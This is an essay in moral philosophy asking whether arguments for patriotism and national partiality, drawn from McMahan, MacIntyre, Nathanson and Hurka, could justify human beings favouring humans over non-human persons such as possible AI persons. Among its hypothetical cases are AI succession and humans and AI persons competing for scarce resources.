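# Patriotism and National Partiality as Models for Loyalty to Humankind

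## What it means to favour one's own, and why the question reaches humankind

Partiality means giving some people's interests more weight than others' because of one's relationship to them, not because they are worth more. Impartiality means giving equal interests equal weight, no matter whose they are. Parents are partial to their children, and friends to their friends. Patriotism is a loyalty to one's own country that others have no equal reason to share, and it extends the same attitude to millions of strangers. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether anything justifies it. A similar question is whether human beings may favour one another over persons who are not human. A person, in this sense, is any being with self-awareness, reasoning and a sense of its own future, whatever its species and whatever it is made of.

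A ferry is sinking, and a Portuguese woman in a small boat has time to reach either one Portuguese passenger or two Moroccans. She knows none of them. In *The Limits of National Partiality*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan observes that most people believe a parent in her place could save her own child and leave two strangers, but he thinks shared nationality is a weaker basis for partiality than family. If she may save her compatriot, nationality must count for something, because she could save two people instead of one and all three are equally worthy. Now suppose the choice is between saving one human being and saving two non-human persons, and all three have the same moral status, meaning that each counts for as much in its own right, apart from its relations to anyone. May a human rescuer save the human?

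### "Worth more" and "ours"

People who answer yes may think that humans are worth more, which is a claim about moral status, or that humans are ours, which is a claim of partiality and is compatible with everyone having equal worth. The rescue as described rules out the first claim, since the three have equal worth. Only the claim of partiality resembles patriotism.

The two are easy to confuse because patriots often praise their compatriots. McMahan shows that such praise does not justify national partiality. If the members of a nation have admirable qualities that are a reason to favour them, foreigners have that reason too. A nation of unusually good people would have no stronger case for mutual partiality than its neighbours. In the same way, if human beings were worth more than other persons, everyone, including those other persons, ought to put human beings first.

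Goodyer's doctoral dissertation on humans and animals, *The Human Factor* (2024), defends favouring human interests on grounds of partiality alone. She rejects both the view that this is a prejudice like racism and the defence that humans have a higher status. She argues that parents may favour their own children while affirming that all children are equal, and that humans may favour one another on the same terms.

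Asking whether a non-human rescuer should save a human or a non-human can reveal which thought a person holds. In *Humans First*, the psychologists Caviola, Schubert and colleagues call people species-relativists if they think every individual should put its own species first, so a non-human should save the non-human. Species-absolutists think humans matter more simply because they are human, so even a non-human should save the human.

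Their experiments show how strongly people favour humans. In one, 253 Americans decided whether a human or a chimpanzee should get a medicine when both had a potentially fatal disease. When the two had equal mental capacities, 70 per cent chose the human and 27 per cent thought either choice equally right. When the chimpanzee had the greater capacities, 53 per cent still chose the human and 29 per cent chose the chimpanzee. Another experiment used invented extraterrestrials whose typical members think, speak and engage in politics much as humans do. Across four pairings of more and less able individuals, 55 per cent of participants favoured the human, 36 per cent would have tossed a coin and 9 per cent favoured the alien. When the choice was between a human and a monkey, 85 per cent favoured the human.

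These figures don't show which of the two thoughts people had, because the chooser was always human and both thoughts then lead to the same choice. Caviola and colleagues therefore also asked what non-human choosers should do. Many participants judged that all individuals should prioritise their own species, though some also treated humans as more valuable in an absolute sense. Both thoughts are common, at least among Americans answering questions online. That doesn't show that either is justified, and the experiments only asked about choices between one life and one other.

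### Reasons that some people have and others lack

The claim that humans are ours depends on a kind of reason that philosophers call agent-relative: a reason that holds for some people and not for others because of who they are or how they are related to those affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* sets out a test that goes back to the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Write the reason as a general rule and see whether the condition in the rule refers back to the agent. Applied to the ferry, the test gives two rules:

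- For every agent *p* and act *A*: if *A* would save someone's life, *p* has a reason to do *A*.
- For every agent *p* and act *A*: if *A* would save the life of one of *p*'s compatriots, *p* has a reason to do *A*.

The rule about saving someone's life is agent-neutral, since anybody in a position to help has the same reason. The rule about compatriots is agent-relative because its condition refers back to *p*, so a Portuguese and a Moroccan rescuer get different reasons from it. The wording also matters a good deal for rules about species. "If *A* would save a human being" is agent-neutral and gives a non-human rescuer the same reason as a human one. Loyalty to humankind needs the agent-relative wording, "If *A* would save a member of *p*'s own species."

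Someone can have both kinds of reason at once. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, Peter and Paul each have a reason to buy Mary a dinner, because she would enjoy it, but Peter has a further reason because he is her friend. Likewise, the woman in the boat has a reason to save each of the three passengers, and on the partialist's view she has an additional reason to save the Portuguese one. Being near a drowning person is different because it only puts a rescuer in a position to help, and anyone else standing there would have had the same duty.

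The tie that supplies the additional reason is a special relation. McMahan writes that people are not all "morally equidistant from one another". This is compatible with their having equal worth, but it means that worth alone does not settle how each person should treat each other person. His list of ties that prompt partiality runs from family, where almost everyone approves of it, to race, where most people condemn it, and it includes species. Lange's (2022) survey of the field, *The ethics of partiality*, also names members of one's own species among those to whom a person might owe special duties. The inclusion of species on such lists proves little about whether favouring one's own species is justified, since McMahan's list also includes race.

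Lange separates partiality that morality permits from partiality that it requires. A permission lets a person do less good than she could in order to favour herself or someone close to her. For example, she may give two units of happiness to an old friend when she could have given five to a stranger. A requirement, which philosophers call an associative duty, is a duty she owes someone because of their relationship, and on most accounts she wrongs that person if she fails in it. If partiality is only permitted, the woman in the boat may save either her compatriot or the two Moroccans. If she has a duty to her compatriot strong enough to outweigh the extra life, she wrongs him by leaving him.

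One can accept permissions to favour one's own without duties to do so, duties without permissions, both or neither, and Lange thinks that accepting both comes closest to common sense. Nationalists usually claim duties. McMahan doubts that mere likeness between people could create them. He says that two philosophers who both prize rational argument might be allowed to favour each other, but neither is obliged to, since a real obligation would not lapse if one of them converted to mysticism. The difference between permission and duty also affects how we should judge a human being who sides with non-human persons. She has betrayed her own kind if loyalty to humankind is required, but has only chosen not to use a permission if it is merely allowed.

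### If we may, so may they

McMahan's main subject is universalist nationalism, the view that all people, with perhaps a few exceptions, may value their own nation, seek its self-determination and favour its members. He does not think it worth discussing the position of nationalists who claim this privilege only for their own nation and expect everyone else to submit. He also allows for detached universalists, who have no strong national feeling themselves but think others are entitled to theirs.

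Universalist nationalism is impartial as a principle, because anyone may apply it to his or her own country. McMahan calls this formal impartiality. But the principle lets each person count some people for more than others, which violates what he calls substantive impartiality. He thinks the serious challenge to nationalism comes from this violation. If a Moroccan passenger asks why his life should matter less to the woman in the boat, pointing out that the rule is the same for everybody does not answer him.

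Caviola and colleagues call the universalist view species-relativism when it is applied to species. If human beings may favour human beings because they are their own, non-human persons may favour theirs. A non-human rescuer who saved one of its own kind and left two humans to drown would be using the same liberty that the human rescuer claimed. Anyone who wants a rule under which everyone puts humans first has to defend the claim that humans are worth more.

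### Three things the loyalty could be to

Loyalty to humankind means favouring human beings, or humanity's continuation, because they are one's own kind. The object of this loyalty could be the people alive now, or the species, including descendants born centuries from now. It could also be human culture and values, meaning the languages, sciences, arts and moral ideas that people have built up and would like to see last.

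A person can usually serve all three together, but they can conflict. Suppose that developing AI quickly would bring medicines in time to save many people who are now old or ill, but would also add to the risk that humanity will not survive the century. Loyalty to the living might favour speed, while loyalty to the species would favour delay. The three can also conflict over AI succession, in which AI systems replace humanity as the beings who inhabit or direct the future. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium in New York whose attendees mostly welcomed that prospect. One of them, a researcher at a major AI company, said he could accept human extinction because AI systems learn from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. His view has some merit if human culture is what matters, but for anyone loyal to living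 people or their descendants, the outcome he accepts is the worst possible one.

National loyalty is similarly ambiguous between loyalty to the nation and loyalty to its members, and McMahan's account depends on the difference. He argues that people owe much of their partiality to the nation itself, a project spanning many generations that gave them their language, much of their outlook and their institutions. They owe it gratitude, and they benefit individual compatriots partly to sustain it. Family duties, by contrast, are owed to particular people. McMahan does not extend the argument to humankind. Someone who did would have to say what takes the place of the nation, and the species is a doubtful candidate. Sandler and Crane (2006), in *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species*, criticise the claim that human beings have a responsibility to promote the good of *Homo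 sapiens* as something distinct from the good of its members. If Sandler and Crane are right, loyalty to the species has to be loyalty to its members, present and future, or to something those members have made.

### The question as it is asked of AI

In April 2026 Elon Musk testified, in his lawsuit against the AI company OpenAI, that the Google co-founder Larry Page had once called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Musk had worried that Page was not taking the dangers of AI seriously. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk placed the exchange in 2015 and called it the reason OpenAI exists. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, an article about Walter Isaacson's book on Musk, dates the quarrel to Musk's birthday party in 2013 and takes its title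 from Musk's reply.

Speciesism is giving similar interests different weight because of species. People mostly use the word as an accusation, but it can also be a plain description, and Musk accepts it in that sense in his reply. He said, in effect, that he was on the side of humans, without claiming that digital minds would feel less or matter less. That is a claim of partiality, but so far it expresses only affection. McMahan warns against resting much on affection, because if caring more about some people were enough to justify putting them first, racists could defend themselves just as easily.

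It is unsettled whether any AI system is a person or soon will be. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, note that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that AI systems might soon be sentient, and that their interests, individually or together, might then outweigh human ones. Suppose that some AI systems are persons with the same moral status as human beings, since only then is loyalty to humankind tested. A firefighter who carries out a child and leaves a laptop behind is not being partial, because the laptop has no interests to weigh.

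Most arguments about what loyalty to humankind would allow come from five positions. Alasdair MacIntyre holds that people learn and sustain morality only as members of a particular community, so loyalty to that community is a condition of having a morality at all. Thomas Hurka holds that a history of doing good together justifies partiality. David Miller regards nations as ethical communities whose members owe one another more than they owe outsiders. All three wrote about countries or nations, and applying their arguments to humankind is a further step. Bernard Williams wrote directly about the human species, and thought that human beings may side with their own kind without first showing that humankind matters more to the universe. Cosmopolitans reply that all persons count equally and that borders have at most derivative moral weight.

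## MacIntyre: loyalty to a community as a condition of morality

In *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, a lecture at the University of Kansas, MacIntyre (1984) sets out a morality that begins with the community. Many defenders of patriotism begin instead with impartial morality and then try to make room in it for love of country.

MacIntyre describes this morality without endorsing it. He thinks philosophers should make a society's convictions explicit so that people can examine them, and he says he cannot offer good reasons for calling patriotism a virtue rather than a vice. Birondo, in *Patriotism and Character*, quotes the philosopher Igor Primoratz, who thinks that anyone familiar with *After Virtue* will doubt MacIntyre's neutrality. Lu (2020), in *How Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, complains only that MacIntyre "never quite answered the question". MacIntyre argues the patriot's case at length and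 then concedes a good deal to its critics.

### What the patriot is loyal to

MacIntyre first separates patriotism, which people can feel only for their own country, from support for a country because of its ideals. During the First World War, Max Weber held that Germany deserved support as the champion of *Kultur*, and Émile Durkheim held that France deserved it as the champion of civilisation. Some American politicians in MacIntyre's day made the same kind of claim about the United States and freedom. In each case the main loyalty is to the ideal, and the reasons hold for anybody. If Durkheim was right, a Dane who cared about civilisation had as much reason as a Frenchman to back France.

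MacIntyre distinguishes patriotism from mindless attachment, because patriots care about their country's merits. But they value those merits as their own country's, and would not value the same merits in the same way in another country. He classes patriotism with marital fidelity, friendship and loyalty to a cricket club, where the regard grows out of a history between particular parties. Gratitude often accompanies such loyalties, but it is not their core, because people owe gratitude to many others to whom they owe no loyalty.

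MacIntyre's contrast between patriotism and loyalty to ideals carries over easily to humankind, though he did not apply it there. Someone who sides with human beings because they stand for reason or compassion is in Durkheim's position, and would have to change sides if AI systems turned out to be more reasonable or compassionate. Someone loyal to humankind in the patriot's sense may be proud of human music, but would stay loyal even if machines composed better.

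### Two conflicts that moderation does not settle

Patriotism conflicts with what MacIntyre calls liberal morality, which requires people to make moral judgments as any rational person would, leaving aside their own interests, affections and social position. Its rules are neutral between competing interests and competing ideas of the good life, and each individual counts for one. For a patriot, however, what she ought to do depends partly on facts such as where she was born and who her parents were.

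One compromise lets people favour their own country within the limits of impartial morality. MacIntyre reports the patriot's complaint that such patriotism is "emasculated", because in some of the most important situations it either conflicts with impartial morality anyway or amounts to little more than slogans.

One such situation is scarcity, when two communities need the same resource to survive. MacIntyre's examples are farmland and pasture in the past and fossil fuels today. Impartial morality would divide the resource so that each individual counts equally. Patriotism requires each side to pursue its own community's interests and to be willing to go to war when survival is at stake. MacIntyre adds that patriotism sometimes requires this willingness for large interests short of survival too.

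Communities also come into conflict over how to live. Some Scottish Gaels, Iroquois and Bedouin regarded raids on their traditional enemies as an essential part of a good life. The settled communities they raided, which lived inside large empires, thought they had a responsibility to subdue such peoples and re-educate them into peaceful work. An impartial judge would have to give equal weight to everyone's needs and beliefs, so a Gael who judged the conflict impartially would no longer be on the Gaels' side.

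### The three premises

So far a liberal could agree with everything and conclude that patriotism is a vice. MacIntyre therefore questions whether liberal morality is the only morality there is. On the liberal account, it matters as little where a person learned her morals as where she learned her mathematics. The morality of patriotism denies this, and its case has three premises:

- People can grasp moral rules only in the form that some particular community gives them.
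- Goods that people enjoy in the life of particular communities are what justify the rules.
- People become moral agents, and remain so, only with the support of their community.

MacIntyre illustrates the premise about learning with the rule that children should honour their parents. Many societies have this rule, but they differ over what honouring means and even over what a father or a mother is. A liberal can reply that everyone starts with local rules and matures by seeing the universal principles behind them. MacIntyre intends the other two premises to block this reply.

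On MacIntyre's view, moral rules are justified by the goods they make possible. A person finds those goods in a particular community, among her own family and neighbours. She might have been just as happy in another community, but the goods she actually has depend on this one. MacIntyre draws the strong conclusion that someone who lost the life of her community would have no reason to be moral.

The premise about support starts from the difficulty of keeping moral rules. Most people sometimes give in to temptation or distraction, and they need others to strengthen and correct them. Members of a community also show each other respect by asking a lot of one another. MacIntyre allows that some people act heroically without this support, but he thinks it a mistake to treat them as typical.

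If all three premises are true, a person cannot treat loyalty to her community as opposed to morality, since without the community she would probably lose her hold on moral standards altogether. MacIntyre stresses that this conclusion is conditional and says that the argument gives no means of deciding whether the premises are true.

Even if they are, patriotism doesn't follow directly. Stephen Nathanson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009) quotes, objects that people would owe their primary loyalty to whichever group gave them their moral understanding, which could be a family, a town or a religion. Needing some community is also different from needing the same community for life. A person cut off from all society may well lose her moral bearings, but emigrants usually keep their consciences and find new neighbours who help to maintain them.

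### The nation as a project, and Adam von Trott

Liberals object that patriotism is irrational because it puts some things permanently beyond criticism. MacIntyre grants that patriots must exempt something from criticism, and he identifies it as "the nation conceived as a project". The project began in the past and gave its members a distinctive moral and political identity, and they are responsible for carrying it into the future. The exemption does not cover governments or their policies, since the patriots Charles Péguy, Charles de Gaulle, Bismarck and Adam von Trott were each at odds with those in power for at least part of their lives. Nor does the project need a state. Garibaldi was loyal to an Italy that was not yet independent, and the Polish patriots of the 1860s were loyal to a Poland that no longer existed as a state.

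Von Trott's case is the hardest for the patriot. He belonged to a small conservative opposition inside Nazi Germany, and the regime executed him after the failed attempt on Hitler's life in 1944. He could have worked for Germany's defeat, but defeat would have destroyed the Germany founded in 1871, so he tried to help replace Hitler from within. To do that he had to appear to serve the regime, and by strengthening his country's cause he unavoidably strengthened the Nazis' as well. His patriotism thus led him to act partly against the overthrow of Nazi Germany. MacIntyre chose the example because that overthrow was clearly in the best interests of mankind, whereas appeals to those interests are usually disputable or vague.

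The patriot has two answers. First, patriots can condemn their rulers by their community's own standards. The Nazis persecuted some German Jews who had won the Iron Cross, and to do so they had to repudiate a German standard of devotion to Germany. Second, patriots may also accept some universal morality, such as Christianity or natural law, that limits what loyalty can require. MacIntyre leaves open whether anyone can consistently hold both patriotism and such a morality. Neither answer guarantees that a patriot will break with her nation when she should, and he concedes that patriotism is "a permanent source of moral danger".

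He then makes the same charge against liberal morality, which he thinks leaves social ties too open to criticism and so tends to dissolve them. People understand their lives as parts of longer stories, and a woman who does not see her life as part of her country's history will not know which of its crimes she must help to repair or which of its benefits she should be grateful for. Political communities also need soldiers who will risk their lives without first judging each war by an impartial standard. A country where most people had accepted liberal morality would depend on the others for its defence. MacIntyre concludes that each side's criticism of the other is right, and he suggests that the central claims of both may be false.

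### Nathanson's moderate patriot

The main reply to MacIntyre is the moderate patriotism that Nathanson developed in 1989 and in a later book. Nathanson's patriot loves her country, identifies with it and will make sacrifices for it, but only within moral limits. She will fight for it only while its war is just, and her concern for all human beings can override her concern for compatriots. Nathanson thinks that an impartial morality can contain partial duties. His example is the Ten Commandments, which are mostly universal in form but include a duty to honour one's own father and mother.

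Nathanson also responds to MacIntyre's two conflicts, as Braedan Zimmer recounts in an essay on moderate patriotism. When two countries need the same resource and only one can have it, the moderate patriot first compares their claims. If the other country's claim is stronger, she may urge her own to sacrifice. If the claims are equal and only one country can survive, she defends hers. A moderate Iroquois patriot could recognise that the raids were wrong, understand what his people would lose by giving them up, and look for another outlet for courage and skill in arms. Nathanson adds that if a practice were beyond criticism whenever a way of life depended on it, no one could condemn slavery, because the plantation way of life depended on it.

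MacIntyre had complained five years earlier that loyalty within such limits is empty. That seems wrong when a country's survival is at stake. Someone who will fight for her own country when the claims are equal has a loyalty that determines which country survives. The complaint has more force in ordinary conflicts, where claims are rarely equal. If loyalty counts only when all other claims are equal, the woman in the boat must save the two Moroccans and leave her compatriot, and nationality will seldom change what anyone does. A moderate patriot can avoid this by giving loyalty more weight than a tie-breaker, but then she has to say how much more.

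On slavery, MacIntyre's patriot can reply that a community may have standards by which its members can condemn its own practices. Communities often do, but whether a particular one does is a matter of luck. The philosopher Marcia Baron presses this point with a dilemma that Birondo discusses. She argues that patriotism is no virtue if patriots may not weigh the interests of outsiders, and that if they may, they are already judging from an impartial standpoint outside their community.

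Birondo thinks there is a way between the two, modelled on friendship. A just person helps a friend before a stranger but will not hire the friend over a better candidate. Her own sense of justice stops her, and she need not step outside her character to consult it. In the same way, a good patriot's other virtues limit what she will do for her country. This describes good patriots well, but it gives little help in criticising a community that has raised its members with a defective sense of justice.

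### Whether anyone learns morality from humankind

A child learns morality from parents, teachers and playmates, in a particular language, and MacIntyre insists that this is always the morality of some specific social order. Nathanson doubts that people owe their morals to the nation more than to the family or the parish. His objection grows stronger as the group grows larger. Humankind has no common way of bringing up children, so nobody learns morality from humanity as a whole.

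Yet all the moralities we know of grew up in human communities and meet needs that people share. MacIntyre remarks that our need for morality would be different if people did not find its rules so hard to obey. In *The Evolution of Morals*, Andrew Oldenquist explains group loyalty, the need to belong and the fear of banishment as products of evolution, since people in clans were safer than people who lived alone or only with close family. Rules about sharing food and caring for the elderly are suited to creatures who go hungry and grow old, but persons who did neither, and who did not mind exile, might need different rules.

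If AI succession ended human communities, it would also end the ways of life that give these moralities their point. A loyal member of any human community has a reason to prevent that, but her reason is loyalty to her own community, which happens to consist of humans, and not to humankind at large. A woman whose moral life depends on Lisbon has the same kind of reason to resist any threat to the city, whether it comes from a human army or from AI systems. The premise about learning gives her no reason to put a Moroccan stranger ahead of a non-human person.

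Oldenquist's own theory makes more room for humankind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty*, he holds that "all morality is tribal morality", and that each of our loyalties, wide or narrow, defines a group within which we are willing to treat equals equally. Humankind could then be a very wide tribe. But a tribe could also include AI persons, and the theory does not explain why loyalty should stop at the boundary of the species.

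A better argument for loyalty to humankind starts from what particular communities teach. Clark, in *Decent Conduct toward Animals*, observes that mainstream moralists since the Axial Era, around the middle of the first millennium BC, have urged that human life most demands love and respect. They taught that people perfect their own humanity by recognising it in everyone else, of whatever creed or race. People can therefore learn loyalty to humankind from their own community, just as MacIntyre's patriot may learn from his nation a justice that extends beyond it. Clark quotes a formula that denied apes were the reader's brothers in order to insist that Native Americans and Africans were. This loyalty binds people because their community taught it, so by the same argument someone whose community taught compassion for every creature that can suffer would have a wider loyalty.

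The premise about goods also only partly supports loyalty to humankind. Raising children and burying the dead are goods or duties everywhere, and they depend on having bodies and lifespans like ours. But MacIntyre holds that people enjoy goods only in particular relationships, so two villages do not share a life just because they both love weddings.

The people who keep someone honest are those she has to face, and she will never meet most of humankind. An AI system that she regularly consults before acting in anger may do more to keep her moral than any stranger on another continent. The premise about support would then give her more reason to be loyal to some AI systems than to most human beings.

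### Humanity as a project with a shared history

A defender of loyalty to humankind might give up the premises about upbringing and keep the idea of a project. People can certainly be loyal to humankind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Victor Frankenstein, who refuses to make a companion for his monster because he does not want to endanger the human race, and notes that such loyalty can be accused of speciesism. But a project in MacIntyre's sense also needs a community that began in the past, has given its members a distinctive identity and claims to govern itself.

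The political theorist Michael Walzer denies that humanity is such a community. In a passage quoted on a Williams College course blog, he writes that it "has members but no memory", and infers that it has no history or culture. Taken literally, this is too strong, because historians can trace the spread of farming, the silver trade and the eradication of smallpox across continents. It is less clear that these events belong to the history of one community. For thousands of years most people in Europe and the Americas did not know of each other, so they could hardly have been carrying on a common enterprise.

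Shared danger may be changing this. In Eurozine's *The climate of history*, the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty writes that his discipline assumes a continuity of human experience across past, present and future. The climate crisis disturbs that assumption because it leads people to imagine a future without human beings. Chakrabarty later developed a philosophy of history for a challenge that faces humanity as a whole. Delestrade (2026), in *Universality in the Climate Catastrophe*, accepts his use of universal categories but argues that he says too little about the particular. A human project faces the same difficulty. Britain burned coal for two centuries, and Bangladesh, which burned very little, now faces floods. A history that attributes warming to humanity as a whole leaves out most of what a Bangladeshi would want in it.

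Garibaldi's example suggests that a project can have a claim to loyalty before it has institutions. Self-government means little to a species with no rivals, but it would mean much more if AI systems began to direct the future. But MacIntyre also says that a nation has collapsed as a project once only reciprocal self-interest binds its members. If human beings came together only because AI systems threatened each of them, they would be allies with no reason of loyalty to stay together after the threat had passed.

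Humanity meets MacIntyre's condition about history more easily. He holds that patriotism is irrational towards a community that has systematically disowned its true history or replaced it with a largely fictitious one. Humanity has no official history to falsify, so the condition does not rule out loyalty to it outright. It does rule out loyalty based on a flattering history in which "we" abolished slavery and walked on the moon, since human beings also owned the slaves and very few people contributed to the moon landings. Unlike the record of shared good on which Hurka relies, the history MacIntyre has in mind includes the community's crimes, because members inherit duties of reparation. Most victims of human crimes were human, so much of what humanity owes would be owed by some of its members to others.

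Honesty about the present may be harder. Birondo argues that the virtue of patriotism cannot coexist with wilful ignorance. He retells the sociologist Francesco Duina's interview with a poor American couple. When Duina suggested that the poor in Europe and Canada get more help from their governments, the woman refused to believe it. Loyalty to humankind brings a similar temptation, because anyone who wants human beings to keep their place in the world has a motive not to look closely at evidence that some AI systems are persons or might carry on the human project themselves.

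If humanity is a project, von Trott's predicament could recur on a larger scale. MacIntyre judged German patriotism by the best interests of mankind, but loyalty to humankind has to be judged by the interests of all persons, human or not. A human government might keep AI persons in servitude, and one of its officials might want to free them. She could help them overthrow the government, but she fears that human beings would never govern themselves again. So she stays in her post and works for reform, even though her work helps to maintain the servitude.

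### Competing for land and electricity

MacIntyre's case of scarce resources needs little change to apply to AI persons and humans. Suppose a population of AI persons, with the same moral status as humans, needs land for data centres and solar panels, and humans need the same land for crops. Both also need the same electricity, the humans for water pumps and hospitals and the AI persons to run at all. There is not enough land or electricity for everyone.

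Under impartial morality, each person counts equally and human beings have no special claim. If MacIntyre's morality of patriotism is extended to species, humans should pursue human interests, AI persons should pursue their own, and both sides may fight if their survival is at stake. Under this view, the two sides have no way to settle disputes except bargaining or force.

A moderate loyalist would compare the claims first, as Nathanson's patriot does. If the AI persons want the land in order to think faster and the humans need it in order to eat, she sides with the humans, as an impartial judge would. If the humans want the electricity for patio heaters and the AI persons will cease to exist without it, she should urge the humans to give way. Her loyalty makes the difference when neither side can survive without the supply and their claims are equally good. She may then defend her own kind,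 and an AI person in her position may do the same.

Humans and AI systems could also come into conflict over ways of life, with humans in the raiders' place. AI systems might come to see eating meat as the settled communities saw the raids, and think they had a responsibility to stop it. Nathanson would advise humans to ask whether the AI systems were right and, if so, to give up the practice while keeping what was good in it. MacIntyre's patriot would side with humans whether or not the AI systems were right.

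MacIntyre's wording also allows for a conflict in which nobody's life is at risk. In his example each side needs the resource for its survival "as a distinctive community", and a community can come to an end while all its members live. For example, a political settlement might give every human being enough food and power for a comfortable life, and leave them free to choose a job, a religion and a spouse, while AI systems take all the important decisions in their towns. Someone who looked only at how well each individual fared might find nothing wrong with this, and liberals could not object that the residents had lost their freedom to choose how to live. MacIntyre's patriot would still object, because a project that includes a claim to self-government has failed. This objection depends on the case for regarding humanity as a single community with such a project, and the residents might care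 much more about the loss of self-government in their own country, such as Portugal or Morocco, than about its loss by humanity as a whole.

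## Hurka: a shared history of doing good

MacIntyre's patriot is loyal to a community with a project of its own, and humanity may never have been such a community. Hurka (1997) argues in *The justification of national partiality* that people who have done good together may favour one another for that reason, even if they share no plan for the future. He asks whether national partiality is more like partiality within a family or within a race. To answer this, he looks for the special relation that justifies partiality in a family, then considers how much of it exists between members of a nation.

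### How a past gives people reasons

Hurka argues that partiality is fitting between people who share a history of jointly producing something good or jointly enduring something bad. Suppose a woman has been married for thirty years to a man who is kind and funny, though other men are kinder and funnier. If those qualities were her whole reason for caring about him, she would have reason to exchange him for one of those men. His kindness also gives their neighbours as much reason to favour him as it gives her. But no other man brought up her children with her or sat up with her while her father was dying. Anyone can see that this past was good, but only the couple lived it, so it gives them reasons to favour each other that their neighbours lack.

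People can have a tie because they endured something together, even if they made nothing, as survivors of a shipwreck do after nine days on a raft. McMahan discusses a similar tie among deaf Americans, many of whom favour other deaf people and distrust hearing people. He thinks deafness itself matters no more, morally, than left-handedness, and that deaf Americans' common exclusion from much of American life justifies their solidarity. But he doubts that being fellow victims matters in itself, and defends the solidarity mainly because it is useful. That defence would lapse if the exclusion ended, whereas Hurka's would still hold because the people who went through it together would still have that history.

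If partiality is a way of honouring a good past, a shared history of wrongdoing does not justify it. Two retired prison-camp guards may have lived in one hut for years, covered for each other and met every spring since. Their shared past may be as close as any marriage, but on this view it does not justify partiality between them, because it contains nothing good to honour.

Where a good history exists, the strength of the tie depends on how closely the parties interacted and how much good came of it.

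### Family, nation and race

Two sisters who grew up together and later cared for their parents have interacted a great deal. The good they have done together is modest in historical terms, though it matters a great deal to them. A nurse in Porto and a bus driver in Faro who have never met interact only through taxes, elections, roads and hospitals. But the Portuguese have together produced goods that no family could, including a democracy after the 1974 revolution and a national health service a few years later. On this account, national partiality therefore has a basis, but a weaker one than family partiality has, because fellow citizens interact much less.

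People do not have a history of acting together just because they share a race. A white woman in Porto and a white man in Auckland, for example, have done nothing together. Where people of one race have worked together for a good end, as black Americans did in the civil rights movement, their tie comes from the movement, and white people who marched in it share that tie. The white South Africans who ran apartheid did act together as whites, but they produced an injustice.

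The account also explains why a feeling of kinship does little to justify partiality. McMahan describes experiments in which people looked at dots flashed on a screen and were told, sometimes falsely, that they belonged to a group who overestimate the number. They then favoured other members of that group. These people shared no past, so on a historical account they had no reason for their partiality, however warmly they felt.

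Shared history may not draw the boundary where a nationalist wants it. Suppose that the Portuguese passenger on the sinking ferry grew up in Toronto and has hardly set foot in Portugal, while the two Moroccans have worked in a Lisbon hospital for twenty years. The woman in the boat then has a stronger tie to the Moroccans, if only history counts. A defender of national partiality could reply that people take on a nation's history when they become members, as a new player takes on a club's record. But then members share the history only through the nation, which weakens the comparison with marriage.

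The philosopher Sarah Stroud also bases partiality on joint activity, but on activity that is still going on. In her example, which appears in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, the cellist in a quintet needs a new bow and cannot afford one. Another member may buy it with money that could have gone to famine relief, because the quintet needs the bow to go on playing Schumann. The member would not have this reason to help if the cellist needed money for something unrelated. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* treats her view as a little too narrow, since it also seems fine to help the cellist practise for a concert with another ensemble. On Stroud's view the reasons stop when the project stops, whereas a shared history can still justify helping an old colleague long after the last concert.

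Philosophers disagree about how much partiality a national history can justify. In *Partiality and Weighing Harm to Non-Combatants*, Lefkowitz (2009) examines Hurka's 2005 conclusion that soldiers should count harm to their own country's civilians for more than harm to the enemy's. On this view, a war can be proportionate even if it kills more enemy civilians than the number of compatriots it saves. The argument relies on an analogy with parents who favour their children, and Lefkowitz finds that the analogy fails. Compatriots also interact much less than parents and children do, so one would expect their reasons to favour each other to be much weaker.

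### Fair play and gratitude

McMahan bases national partiality on what people have received. One source is fair play, which requires someone who joins a cooperative scheme and benefits from others' contributions to do his share. A farmer who waters his field from a channel that his neighbours keep clear owes them some digging, but owes none to the farmers in the next valley. Compatriots cooperate in this way through the state and the economy, and by maintaining a culture and passing it on.

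Fair play and shared history often tie us to the same people, but not always. Two engineers who spend a year building wells in a foreign country have done a great deal of good together, nearly all of it for others. Their shared history ties them to each other, but fair play hardly does, since neither has benefited much from the other's work.

The other source is gratitude to the nation itself. McMahan thinks people should preserve their nation's institutions, treasures and customs and pass them on, even if the nation is no better than its neighbours, just as children may owe gratitude to ordinary parents. If the nation has faults, gratitude may call for improving it by borrowing from other cultures. Because people owe these duties to the nation and only indirectly to one another, he denies that they are associative duties. They are closer to the ordinary obligations of a citizen.

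He does not apply either argument to humankind. Fair play would cover anyone who takes part in worldwide cooperation, such as an Ethiopian coffee grower or a woman in Lisbon who drinks the coffee. It would leave out the people of North Sentinel Island, who refuse contact with outsiders. Fair play would give a rescuer no reason to prefer one of them to a non-human person, and it would favour the non-human person if that person had taken part in the cooperation.

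There are stronger grounds for gratitude. Europeans learned their numerals from Arabic writers, who got them from India, and farmers in Mexico first bred the maize that now feeds much of southern Africa. Most of these benefactors are dead and never thought about the people who would benefit, but their heirs can still repay them in a way by looking after what they left. MacIntyre points out that people owe gratitude to many others to whom they owe no loyalty. This is a serious difficulty, because people may owe the inventors of the numerals only thanks.

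Even if gratitude to humankind is a duty, its importance varies greatly from one choice to another. Saving one of about eight billion human beings does almost nothing for humankind as a whole, so gratitude would give a rescuer little reason to choose a human over a non-human person. It would matter much more if all of humankind were in danger. But a person grateful for arithmetic and medicine might want above all that somebody continue them, and AI systems could do that after human beings were gone. Gratitude therefore counts against AI succession only if people owe it to humanity itself as well as to its works.

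### Keeping what already exists

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, apply the idea of a shared history to the human species. They discuss human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's bodies, minds or characters. Opponents of enhancement often say that human nature has value in itself. Critics ask why traits that evolution produced blindly should have such value. The three philosophers explore another objection to enhancement, that people may want to keep human nature because it is their own.

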